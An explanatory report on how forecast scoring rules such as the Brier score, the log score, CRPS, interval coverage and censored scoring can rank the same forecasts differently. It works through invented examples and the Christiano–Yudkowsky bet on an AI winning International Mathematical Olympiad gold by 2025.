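# How the choice of scoring rule changes verdicts on who forecast AI progress well

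## How a forecast can be scored

Forecast scoring compares a prediction with what later happened and puts a number on the match. Much of its theory comes from meteorology, and economists, psychologists and the operators of online forecasting sites use it too. Researchers answering surveys, contestants in forecasting tournaments, company executives and writers of scenarios have publicly predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) systems would reach certain abilities, and enough of those dates have passed for people to start grading the predictions. The grades often conflict, even for one person on one record. Suppose that in 2021 someone expected an AI system to pass a certain hard examination in 2030, that most specialists said 2045, and that a system passed in 2025. This forecaster was five years out, but was also four times closer than the specialists and right that progress would be faster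 than they expected. If the same person had called a pass before 2026 almost impossible, that was a bad mistake, which neither of the other descriptions reflects. All of these verdicts are accurate, but each measures something different about the prediction.

### What a prediction contains

Predictions about AI come as dates, numbers, ranges, yes/no probabilities and full distributions. A milestone date is the date by which a forecaster expects a named AI achievement. A number might be the score the forecaster expects the best system to get on some test by next summer. A range gives lower and upper bounds for a date or number, usually with a stated confidence, so 80% ranges should contain the true value four times in five. A yes/no probability attaches a percentage to a question with a deadline, such as 40% on "before 2027". A full distribution spreads probability over all possible outcomes,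 so readers can work out the chance of any year, range or deadline from it.

The other forms are all summaries of a distribution, and the choice of summary can change how accurate a forecast looks. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, give an example from outside AI: a forecast of how many months a product from an assembly line will last. The forecast is a single curve with a long tail on the late side. Its mean is 6.00 months, its median (the point with half the probability on each side) is 5.67, and its middle half runs from 4.22 to 7.42. Its peak, the most likely moment, is at 5 months (own arithmetic). Someone who holds this belief could truthfully publish 5, 5.67 or 6 months as "the forecast". If the product fails at month 5, the first answer is exactly right and the last is a month off.

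Beliefs about AI milestones often have a much longer late tail, with some probability on "in fifty years" or "never". The mean can then be decades later than the median, and any probability on "never" makes it infinite. So it matters which summary a forecaster meant, and often nobody asked. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, describes the same ambiguity in economic surveys. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks what inflation its respondents "expect", which a statistician reads as a request for the mean. The older Livingston survey asks only for "your forecast" and doesn't specify which type.

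Reconstructing a full distribution from a summary takes guesswork. If a forecast gives only "2028", the grader must guess the spread around it, and "40% before 2027" gives only one point on the cumulative distribution. This limits how old predictions can be scored, because some rules need the whole distribution and most public predictions never included one.

Scoring a forecast also requires a resolution, which is a decision, under rules written in advance, on how the question came out. Every score takes the resolution as given, but a vague question can shift the date counted as the actual one by months.

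### The rules and their formulas

In the table below, y is the outcome (an actual date or number), m is the forecast median, and p is the stated probability of "yes". F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome being at most x (or, for a date, no later than x), and f(x) is the forecast's probability density at x.

| Rule | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Date error | abs(m − y); lower is better | a central guess close to the actual date |
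| Within-threshold score | 1 if abs(m − y) ≤ d, otherwise 0 | landing inside a margin d fixed beforehand |
| Direction score | 1 if forecast and outcome fall on the same side of a reference point, otherwise 0 | picking the right side |
| Brier score | (p − o)², where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no; lower is better | confidence in the right answer, with a steep charge for confidence in the wrong one |
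| Log score | −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, or −log₂ f(y) for a date or number; lower is better | probability on exactly what happened |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx; lower is better | probability on or near what happened |
| Interval coverage | ranges that contained y ÷ all ranges stated | ranges of the right width, over many questions |

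The date error and the within-threshold score both use one number from each forecast and ignore how sure the forecaster was. The within-threshold score also ignores the size of a miss. With a margin of two years, an error of 23 months is a hit, while errors of 25 months and thirty years count equally as misses. A forecaster has the best chance of a hit by naming the middle of whichever window holds the most probability, which for a lopsided belief is not the median. In the product example, with a margin of one month either way, the best answer is about 5.07 months, below the median of 5.67 (own arithmetic).

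A direction score needs a reference point, which may be 50%, today's value or the consensus of other forecasters. When the reference is 50%, the rule is the yes/no case of the zero-one score described in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). The zero-one score gives credit if the outcome with the highest stated probability occurs. Forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore both get full credit if the event happens and none if it doesn't.

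The Brier score dates from 1950 and suits yes/no questions. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a permanent 50% always scores 0.25. Published figures can be compared directly only if they use the same version of the score. Gneiting and Raftery's version adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no", which doubles all of these numbers.

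With logarithms to base 2, the log score is measured in bits. Du (2020) explains in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a forecaster who leads another by one bit put, on average, twice as much probability on what happened. For forecasts of dates and numbers, only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because the scores themselves depend on the units. Restating a forecast in months instead of years divides the height of its probability curve by 12, which adds about 3.6 bits to every forecaster's score.

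The Brier and log scores treat unlikely events differently. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are far apart, at 6.6 and 10.0 bits (own arithmetic). Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, therefore describe the choice between the two as a value judgment, since choosing the log score means treating 0.01 and 0.001 as very different probabilities. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards.

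The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to a forecast of a date by splitting it into yes/no questions, one for each possible date, about whether the event will have happened by then. Adding up the Brier scores over time gives a total in years. If the forecaster gave only a single date, CRPS equals the gap between that date and the actual one, so Gneiting and Raftery recommend it for directly comparing single-date forecasts with full distributions.

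Interval coverage tests calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. It needs many forecasts, because a single 80% range either contains the truth or does not. Forecasters can also game it, since someone who states four absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one will reach 80% coverage with no knowledge of the subject. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the goal of forecasting as being as sharp (concentrated) as possible while staying calibrated. They put forward an interval score that adds a penalty proportional to the width of the range and a penalty for how far the truth fell outside it.

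### Rules that pay for exaggeration

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are strictly proper, and so is CRPS for forecasts with a finite mean. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same score from reporting 95%.

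The linear score, the simplest scheme, can reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. It equals the probability that the forecaster put on the outcome, so higher is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely. An honest report scores 0.70 if the event happens and 0.30 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A report of 100% scores 1 or 0, for an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest report has the better expected score, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, against 0.30 for the 100% report. The log score penalizes the 100% report more heavily, because by the forecaster's own estimate it has a 30% chance of an infinite penalty.

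In a simulation by Taggart and colleagues, the linear score ranks a worse forecaster above a better one. They generated 10,000 product lifetimes, each the sum of three random stages, and gave invented forecasters different amounts of knowledge. "Hannah" knows how long the first two stages took and has the correct distribution for the last. "Penny" also knows the first two but believes the last will take half as long as it does on average, so her forecasts are too early and too narrow. Any sound rule should put Hannah first. Lower is better on all the scores given here, with the sign of the linear score reversed to match. Hannah beats Penny on CRPS (0.495 against 0.576) and on the log score (0.992 against 1.290, in natural-logarithm units), but loses to her on the linear score (−0.502 against −0.670).

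Even a grader of AI forecasts who doesn't use the linear score by name might well ask how much probability someone put within a year of the actual date. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a weather score of this kind, which adds up the forecast probability near the observed value, and find that it is not proper either.

Date error is a fair test only of medians. When Taggart and colleagues took the mean of each simulated forecast and scored it by absolute error, Penny's error was again lower than Hannah's, 0.706 to 0.729. When they used the medians instead, Hannah's was lower, 0.686 to 0.754. No scoring rule makes the "most likely year", the peak of the distribution, the best thing to report for forecasts in general. A published year that could be a mean, a median or a peak can therefore lose on date error even if its author believed nothing wrong.

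### Two forecasters and one event

An invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. A milestone arrives at the start of 2025. Two forecasters had each predicted its date with a normal distribution (a bell curve). Forecaster A's was centered on the start of 2026, with a standard deviation of 0.4 years, and Forecaster B's on the start of 2028, with a standard deviation of 3 years.

Gneiting and Raftery give a closed-form formula for the CRPS of a normal forecast. Written so that lower scores are better, it is s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where s is the forecast's standard deviation, z is the distance from the median to the outcome in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z.

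For A, z = −2.5, and the formula gives 0.4 × (2.469 + 0.035 − 0.564) = 0.776 years. For B, z = −1, and the formula gives 3 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564) = 1.807 years. The log score depends only on the height of each curve at the outcome. A's height is φ(2.5)/0.4 = 0.0438 per year, which gives a score of 4.51 bits, and B's is φ(1)/3 = 0.0807 per year, which gives 3.63 bits. All the figures in the table were calculated for this report from the formulas above.

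| Rule | A | B | Ahead | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date error | 1 year | 3 years | A | the nearer median |
| Within two years | hit | miss | A | a median inside the margin |
| Direction, "before 2027" | right | wrong | A | a median on the correct side |
| Brier score, "before 2027" | 0.00004 | 0.40 | A | near-certainty that proved right |
| Brier score, "before July 2025" | 0.80 | 0.64 | B | more probability on an early arrival |
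| CRPS | 0.78 | 1.81 | A | most of the probability close to the event |
| 80% range | 2025.5 to 2026.5, miss | 2024.2 to 2031.8, hit | B | a range wide enough to contain the event |
| Log score, exact date | 4.51 bits | 3.63 bits | B | a higher curve at the moment itself |

A scores better on most of the rows, but the rows that A loses reflect a real fault in A's forecast, which gave only a 0.6% chance that the milestone would come so early. B's forecast was vague and rather late, but it gave a 16% chance. CRPS adds up distance over the whole curve, so A scores much better on it, because nearly all of A's probability lay within two years of the event while much of B's ran on into the 2030s. The log score uses only the height of the curve at the date of the event, where B's was 1.8 times as high as A's, so B scores better.

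However, B's win depends on the exact date and on how finely the resolution divides time. If the milestone had arrived after about 9 February 2025, still nearly eleven months before A's median, A would have won on the log score as well. A also wins if the outcome is recorded only as "some time in 2025", with 1.0 bit against B's 3.4, because A gave that year 49% and B gave it 9%. Many AI questions resolve to a year, and for those the log score would favor the same forecaster as the date error.

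The Brier score can also rank either A or B first, depending on the deadline in the question. A leads on "before 2027" and B leads on "before July 2025", though the forecasts and the event are the same. B's curve gives the higher probability for every deadline up to about 10 September 2025, and A's for every deadline after that. Whoever writes the question can therefore settle the ranking by choosing the deadline, without knowing the outcome. A record of a few yes/no questions is weaker evidence than the exactness of the Brier score suggests.

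### Why proper rules disagree

One event is little evidence for judging a forecaster, but scoring rules can still disagree over a long record. In the long run, every strictly proper rule ranks the perfect forecaster, whose distribution is the true one, first, but propriety does not fix the order of the others. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently "even for infinite amounts of data", and that this is unavoidable.

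Patton showed that two forecast distributions rank in the same order under every proper scoring rule if three conditions hold. One forecaster must know everything the other knows and more, both models must have the right form, and neither model may contain error from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any condition fails, the order can depend on the rule.

He illustrates this with simulated daily stock returns. One forecast uses a bell curve, which is the wrong shape for the data, and the other uses the pattern of the last 100 days, which has the right shape but a lot of noise. The bell curve scores better on a version of CRPS that weights all outcomes equally, but the other forecast scores better when large losses get enough extra weight. Rankings of real forecasts can change in the same way. Professional forecasters and the Michigan consumer survey had similar accuracy on US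 inflation, with the professionals slightly ahead on squared error, but the order switched under measures that penalized errors on one side more heavily.

People forecasting AI probably can't meet Patton's conditions. An engineer inside a laboratory has seen unreleased systems, and an economist outside it may know far more about how slowly companies adopt technology, so neither knows everything the other does. Nobody has a correct model of the field, and there is little data. Patton advises telling forecasters in advance exactly which measure will be used to grade them. It is too late to do that for most public statements about AI, so a grader's choice of measure will partly determine who scores best.

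The disagreements between proper rules follow a pattern. Du compares two forecasters who both have the centre right and the width wrong. Suppose the truth is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one forecaster says 2 and the other 0.5. The too-wide forecast does better on the log score, averaging 2.51 bits against 3.21. The too-narrow forecast does better on CRPS, averaging 0.61 against 0.66 (own arithmetic for these widths). A perfect forecaster beats both on both rules, with 2.05 bits and 0.56. Du warns against concluding from this one example that either rule generally favours wide or narrow forecasts.

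Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves a more general result about errors of equal size in opposite directions. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one forecaster says 60% and another 80%. Over many such events, the Brier score rates them equally on average. The log score favours the 60% forecast because it is less certain, giving it 0.912 bits against 0.922 (own arithmetic; lower is better). The spherical score, a less common proper rule that divides the probability on the outcome by the overall length of the forecast vector, favours the 80% forecast. Machete concludes that picking a rule "amounts to deciding preferred departures" from the truth. He would use the log score for droughts, where too low a probability leaves a region short of water, and the spherical score for extreme inflation, where too high a probability could itself set off panic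 buying.

Du goes further and argues that every evaluation should include the log score, because it is the only proper rule for continuous quantities that depends solely on the probability density the forecast gave the outcome. CRPS gives a forecast its best score when the outcome falls at the median, even if the forecast had ruled that value out. For example, a forecast that a technology will arrive either very soon or very late, and never in between, can get its best CRPS if the technology arrives in between. Du also shows that CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently when they are converted from wind speed to wind power. The log score keeps the same ranking, because a smooth change of scale shifts every forecast's score by the same amount. This matters for AI because people forecast some quantities on an ordinary scale and others, such as computing power, by orders of magnitude.

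The case against the log score is that it gives no credit for being close. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists want rules sensitive to distance, and they present CRPS partly as an answer to that. This seems reasonable for AI milestones too, because the exact date of an achievement often depends on the wording of a question or the timing of a press release. The log score uses only the forecast's probability density at that date, so if the forecast is narrow, all of that noise passes into the score. The log score is most useful for exposing people who declared something impossible shortly before it happened.

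Even within one family of scoring rules, rankings can depend on a parameter's value. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares two models' forecasts under the energy score, which generalises CRPS by adding an adjustable exponent and equals CRPS when the exponent is 1. One model scores better when the exponent is below about 1, but the ranking changes above that.

### Scoring against a baseline

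A CRPS of 0.78 years can be judged good or bad only by comparison with another score. A baseline forecast, which follows a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues", supplies that comparison. The usual measure is a skill score, (S − S_base) ÷ (S_best − S_base), where S is the forecaster's average score, S_base is the baseline's and S_best is that of a perfect forecast. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. If the baseline on the question "before 2027" is a forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, forecaster A has a skill of almost exactly 1 and B has 1 − 0.398/0.25, or about −0.59.

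The choice of baseline alone can decide the verdict. Suppose the best AI system scores 50 points on a test, the existing trend points to 70 in a year, and a forecaster predicts 60. If the result is 75, the forecaster's error is 15 points, which is smaller than the 25-point error from assuming no change but larger than the 5-point error from assuming the trend continues. The baseline also matters when scoring direction, because the forecaster correctly predicted that the score would rise but wrongly predicted that it would end up below the trend.

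Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. For the Brier skill score, this gain fades as the number of independent questions grows, but ten questions are too few to rely on that. They add that average scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of questions. A forecaster who answered only the easy half of a tournament may have a better average than a more skilful one who answered all of it.

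### Questions that are still open

Many AI forecasts are open questions, meaning that their deadline or event is still to come, so a grader can score them only in part. Leaving them out distorts the result, because the events that have already happened are the ones that came early. Scoring only those events gives an advantage to forecasters who lean towards early dates, and no credit yet to those who rightly said "not for a long time". Yes/no questions have the same asymmetry. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve to yes on any day until then, but to no only when 2030 arrives.

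Taggart and colleagues measured the effect in their simulation. They ended observation after four months, when about 21% of the products had failed, and scored only those. Penny, whose forecasts were systematically too early, got a better (lower) CRPS than Hannah, 0.237 against 0.315. A published variant, the survival CRPS, includes the pending cases but scores them with a different formula from the finished ones. It also ranked Penny first when observation ended after two months.

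The grader can fix this by cutting off the forecasts and the outcomes at the same date, c. For CRPS, the grader adds up the Brier scores for all deadlines up to c. For the log score, an event that has happened by c scores −log₂ f(y), as usual, and one that has not scores −log₂(1 − F(c)), where 1 − F(c) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event not happening by c. Both versions put Hannah back in first place. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* gives the general method, which is to apply any strictly proper rule to the cut-off forecast. The rule then stays strictly proper for the part of the forecast up to c.

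Methods similar to this one can still go wrong. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes a conditional version of the log score that counts only the outcomes of interest and judges each forecast as if such an outcome were certain to occur. The score therefore ignores how likely the forecaster thought such an outcome was, which is often the main point in dispute. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) tests scores for event times that a study observes only in part. Scores that filled the gaps with values taken from the forecast being scored sometimes rated a wrong forecast above the true one. Scores that did not use the forecast in this way ranked the forecasts correctly.

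When the grader sees events only up to a fixed date, a scoring function can still make it best for forecasters to report their median, a range with fixed percentiles or a full distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring function can do this for the mean.

Even with a sound method, the ranking can depend on the cut-off. In the same simulation, "Omar" knows as much as Hannah but overestimates the length of the last stage by a factor of three, while "Muli" knows only the first stage but uses that knowledge correctly. With a cut-off at six months, Omar has the better (lower) CRPS, 0.380 to Muli's 0.440. At twelve months, Muli has the better score, 0.920 to Omar's 0.943. Their forecasts are the same in both cases, but the longer window includes later deadlines, where Omar's late predictions hurt his score more.

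The invented forecasters A and B show how much such a score can change once the milestone arrives. Suppose it has still not arrived on 1 January 2027. A, whose median was 2026, gave this a 0.6% chance and has a cut-off log score of 7.3 bits, while B gave it 63% and has 0.7 bits. B also leads on cut-off CRPS, with 0.16 years to A's 0.78. If the milestone then arrives the next day, both forecasts can be scored in full. B still leads on the log score, with 3.0 bits to A's 4.5. But B's CRPS rises to 0.83 while A's stays at 0.78, so A is ahead again. B's CRPS rises because all the probability B placed on later dates now counts as error (own arithmetic throughout).

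## The bet on a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on keeping advanced AI under human control, were arguing online about how abruptly AI would improve, and they looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected sudden jumps. Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, expected fast but continuous progress. Most of their disagreements could not be tested for a long time, but within a few years they could find out whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Each publicly gave a probability that it would, and in July 2025 an AI reached that level.

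The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who come in national teams of up to six but work alone. They get three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42, and about the top 8% of contestants receive gold. The answers are written proofs. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a briefing from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

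### The odds they gave

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in early 2022. In it, Christiano gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. He reached 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, which made him revise his first guesses substantially. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said "at least 16%".

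The two borrowed their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that could win gold. Its rules required the builders to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed, so his probability covered only whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

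"At least 16%" is hard to score, because 17% and 60% both satisfy it. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to state a higher probability in advance if he had one, so that Christiano would earn more credit if no AI won. He then emailed Yudkowsky and announced that he would treat the prediction as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky's actual probability was higher, the scores below understate how well he did.

Christiano was uneasy about the bet. He wished Yudkowsky were the one with the extreme position, and he guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability even higher than 16%. One reader of his post gave 30%. Another placed bets that moved the price on a new market from 58% to 40% at Manifold, a site where people trade play money on forecasts.

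Yudkowsky pointed out that before they settled on this question, he had named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a $10 trillion training run or the world economy doubling within four years. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to design a bet that would pay out before Yudkowsky expected the world to end. The questions on which two people can agree terms are a skewed sample of their disagreements, and here the sample was a single question. Christiano was less likely than Yudkowsky to be surprised by the result, but he had more to lose if he was.

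### How it resolved

Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

A year earlier Google's systems had scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. But they took much longer than contestants are allowed, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language. Christiano had loosely guessed 20% for "bronze or silver" and written beforehand that such a result would earn Yudkowsky nothing.

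OpenAI was the first to announce a gold-medal result in 2025, and readers of Christiano's post initially disagreed about whether it settled the bet. One thought the announcement did not yet meet the bet's standards, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. The price on Manifold jumped to 93%, and the market later resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

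Christiano would have won the bet if it had required the AI to be open-source, because OpenAI and Google had not published their winning models. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a forecasting site, kept that condition and stayed open after the July 2025 results, with an estimated date of 15 August 2026.

### Four probabilities on one event

Two more forecasts of Olympiad gold come from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. Its 169 participants were a mix of domain experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records), according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the July 2025 result a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts gave it 8.6%.

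The table shows how all four forecasts scored on the actual outcome and how they would have scored if no AI had won gold by 2025. Lower scores are better. The scores are this report's own calculations from the probabilities in the second column.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score, actual | Brier score, had no AI won | Log score, actual | Log score, had no AI won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
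| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 5.4 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 | 3.6 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 | 3.5 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 | 2.6 bits | 0.25 bits |

All four forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, so they do equally badly on that rule. A forecast of 50% would have beaten all of them on the other two rules, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 1 bit. At least one person was on the right side of 50%. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a bet made at even odds in early 2023, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 50%. That bettor had seen an extra year of progress.

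Measuring direction from the group's median changes the result again. The median of the four probabilities is 8.3%, so the domain experts, at 8.6%, are on the right side and Christiano, at 8%, is on the wrong one. A difference of 0.6 percentage points is too small to take very seriously.

The Brier and log scores rank the four forecasts in the same order, as they must with a single yes/no event, but Christiano is closer to the superforecasters on the Brier score and closer to Yudkowsky on the log score. When an event that forecasters thought unlikely happens, the gap between two Brier scores is a little under twice the gap between the probabilities. Christiano's 8% was 5.7 percentage points above the superforecasters' 2.3% and 8 points below Yudkowsky's 16%, so he beat the superforecasters by 0.11 and lost to Yudkowsky by 0.14. The log score depends on the ratio of the probabilities. Christiano's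 probability was about three and a half times the superforecasters', which put him 1.8 bits ahead of them, and Yudkowsky's was twice Christiano's, which put Yudkowsky one bit ahead of him.

The superforecasters' penalty is more than double Yudkowsky's on the log score but only about a third larger on the Brier score.

If no AI had won, the superforecasters would have come first and Yudkowsky last, with only about a fifth of a bit between them. Yudkowsky would have lost to Christiano by 0.13 bits, the "1/8th of a bit" that Christiano calculated in advance, whereas he stood to gain a full bit on Christiano if an AI won.

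The bet was still fair. Both men thought "no" was much more likely, and Christiano's small, frequent gains could balance a rare large loss. The two would have had equal expected log scores if the true chance was about 11.6%, and equal expected Brier scores if it was 12% (own arithmetic). The bet could only test whether the true chance was above or below roughly 12%, and a single result is weak evidence about that. An event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve. Christiano would have needed about eight similar questions ending in "no" to recover the bit he lost on this one.

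### The same forecasts as dates

The tournament's participants also forecast the year in which an AI would first win gold. The superforecasters' median was about 2035 and the domain experts' about 2030. Measured from July 2025, the medians were roughly ten and five years too late. Under a within-threshold score with a two-year margin, both are misses.

The experts' date error was half that of the superforecasters. Their log score was 1.9 bits better because they had put 3.7 times as much probability on gold by 2025. Their Brier score was only about an eighth better.

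Christiano and Yudkowsky never gave a year, so they have no date error. Their numbers imply only that both had medians later than 2025. Extrapolating from those numbers, for instance by assuming the same chance of gold every year, can be very inaccurate, as the tournament shows. At a constant yearly chance, the superforecasters' 2.3% would not have grown to 50% until the next century, but their actual median was about 2035. They evidently expected the yearly chance to rise steeply after 2025, and Christiano may have too.

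### The forecast on the hardest problem

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would be able to solve the single hardest problem in one of the same four contests. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing each paper, but decided it was better to commit to a procedure. Problem 6, the last problem on the second day, counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 counts instead.

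In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied and problem 6 was the hardest. No AI system solved it, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that none found even the right final answer. Evan Chen, a US team coach who rates the difficulty of IMO problems, rated it 50, which only two other problems had reached since 2000.

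The 2024 contest was a closer call. Google's silver-medal system proved problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's second exception applied, and the system had not solved problem 3. It had also run far over the time limit, so the result would have been a "no" even if the rule had just said "problem 6". Under Christiano's own definition, the event he gave a 4% chance did not happen in any of the four years. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 a year later, at the July 2026 contest.

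Some readers had warned that the definition was a bad measure of difficulty for machines. One pointed out that problem 3 of the 2005 contest has a one-line proof for a program with the right algebraic tool, and said he would bet on the hardest problem before he bet on gold. Another, who had won a silver medal at the 2016 IMO and served on the jury of a similar contest, argued that gold should be much more likely than the hardest problem, because a program could collect points on geometry and other mechanical problems. He said such a program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, which was combinatorics. At the 2025 contest, AI systems scored 35 points and failed on problem 6, which was again combinatorics, although they were general models and not the specialised program he had in mind.

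How much the second forecast helps Christiano depends on the scoring rule and on what it is compared with. His 4% forecast of something that didn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0016 and a log score of 0.06 bits. Averaged over his two forecasts, his Brier score falls from 0.85 to 0.42 and his log score from 3.6 bits to 1.9. His direction score goes from zero out of one to one out of two. On the Brier and log averages, he appears to be ahead of Yudkowsky, who scores 0.71 and 2.6 bits.

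That comparison is unfair because Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem, so he was graded only on the gold medal, the harder question to forecast. To compare them fairly, we can consider what he might have said. If he had given the hardest problem 8%, also twice Christiano's figure, he would have lost 0.06 bits on it and kept a lead of 0.94 bits. At 16%, the same as his forecast for gold, he would still have led by 0.81 bits. He would have lost his lead only by giving the hardest problem more than 52% under the log score, or more than about 38% under the Brier score (own arithmetic). Nothing he wrote suggests a forecast that high.

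Treating the two forecasts as separate questions is also generous to Christiano, because they overlap. If any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also have won gold, his 8% for gold divides into 4% for gold with the hardest problem and 4% for gold without it. An AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, so his score is −log₂ 0.04, or 4.6 bits, which is one bit worse than his 3.6 bits for gold alone. On that assumption, his forecasts implied a 50% chance that an AI that won gold could also solve the hardest problem. If some of his 4% for the hardest problem was for a lucky solution by an AI that failed to win gold, which he did think possible, the penalty is smaller, but it can't fall below 3.6 bits.

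### How much one bet should move anyone

Before the result, Christiano wrote down what he would concede if an AI won gold. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. He would take the gold medal as some evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general, and he would give Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit".

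A bit of credit works like a bit on the log score. Someone who trusts the two men equally would mix their forecasts half and half, then after each event multiply each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. After the gold medal the weights are 0.16 to 0.08, so Yudkowsky's is double Christiano's. A Manifold user who commented on the post worked out an equivalent bet in play money. Both men start with 1,000 and bet at 9 to 1, with Christiano risking 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. A gold medal leaves Yudkowsky with twice as much as Christiano, but if no AI wins, Christiano has only 1.08 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano's concession on 2040 is about the same size as the update from the gold medal, since going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds (own arithmetic).

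Christiano originally advised giving Yudkowsky "2x my weight" after a gold medal, and giving Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight otherwise. Another commenter objected that this was far too strong when neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested something more like 1.05 times and 1.005 times. After a gold medal, someone who had trusted both men equally would then give Yudkowsky about 51% of the weight, compared with 67% under Christiano's rule. The commenter also wanted a larger update if an AI won in 2022 than if it won in 2025, but a yes/no score with a 2025 deadline would be the same in both cases.

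Christiano largely agreed. He withdrew the advice, moved it to a footnote, and wrote that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other". His reasons were that people already have other evidence about the two men, which overlaps with this result, and that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, while people want to know whose picture of AI is right.

The second reason seems stronger. The doubling is correct arithmetic for 8% and 16%, but those numbers were only loosely connected to the two theories. If another week of work would have brought the two men to 11% and 13%, the gold medal would have favoured Yudkowsky's theory by a factor of 1.18, about a quarter of a bit. Christiano had said in advance that the bet had little to do with the larger dispute. His forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in. The field had hardly any trend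 to extrapolate, and investment in automated theorem proving had been low, so the result was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people compete.

Epoch AI also argues for a small update because the 2025 paper was unusual. An IMO paper normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had five that Chen rated at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and one that was close to impossible. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad that spring. Epoch therefore sees the five solutions as evidence of better reliability, since each model had one attempt per problem and left no logical gaps, but not of a new kind of reasoning. Christiano had anticipated this kind of luck. He had put the probability of gold well above that of solving the hardest problem, partly because an AI would get four tries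 and four solved problems are enough for gold in some years. He had also written that gold without the hardest problem, which is what happened, would shift his view in the same direction, but somewhat less.

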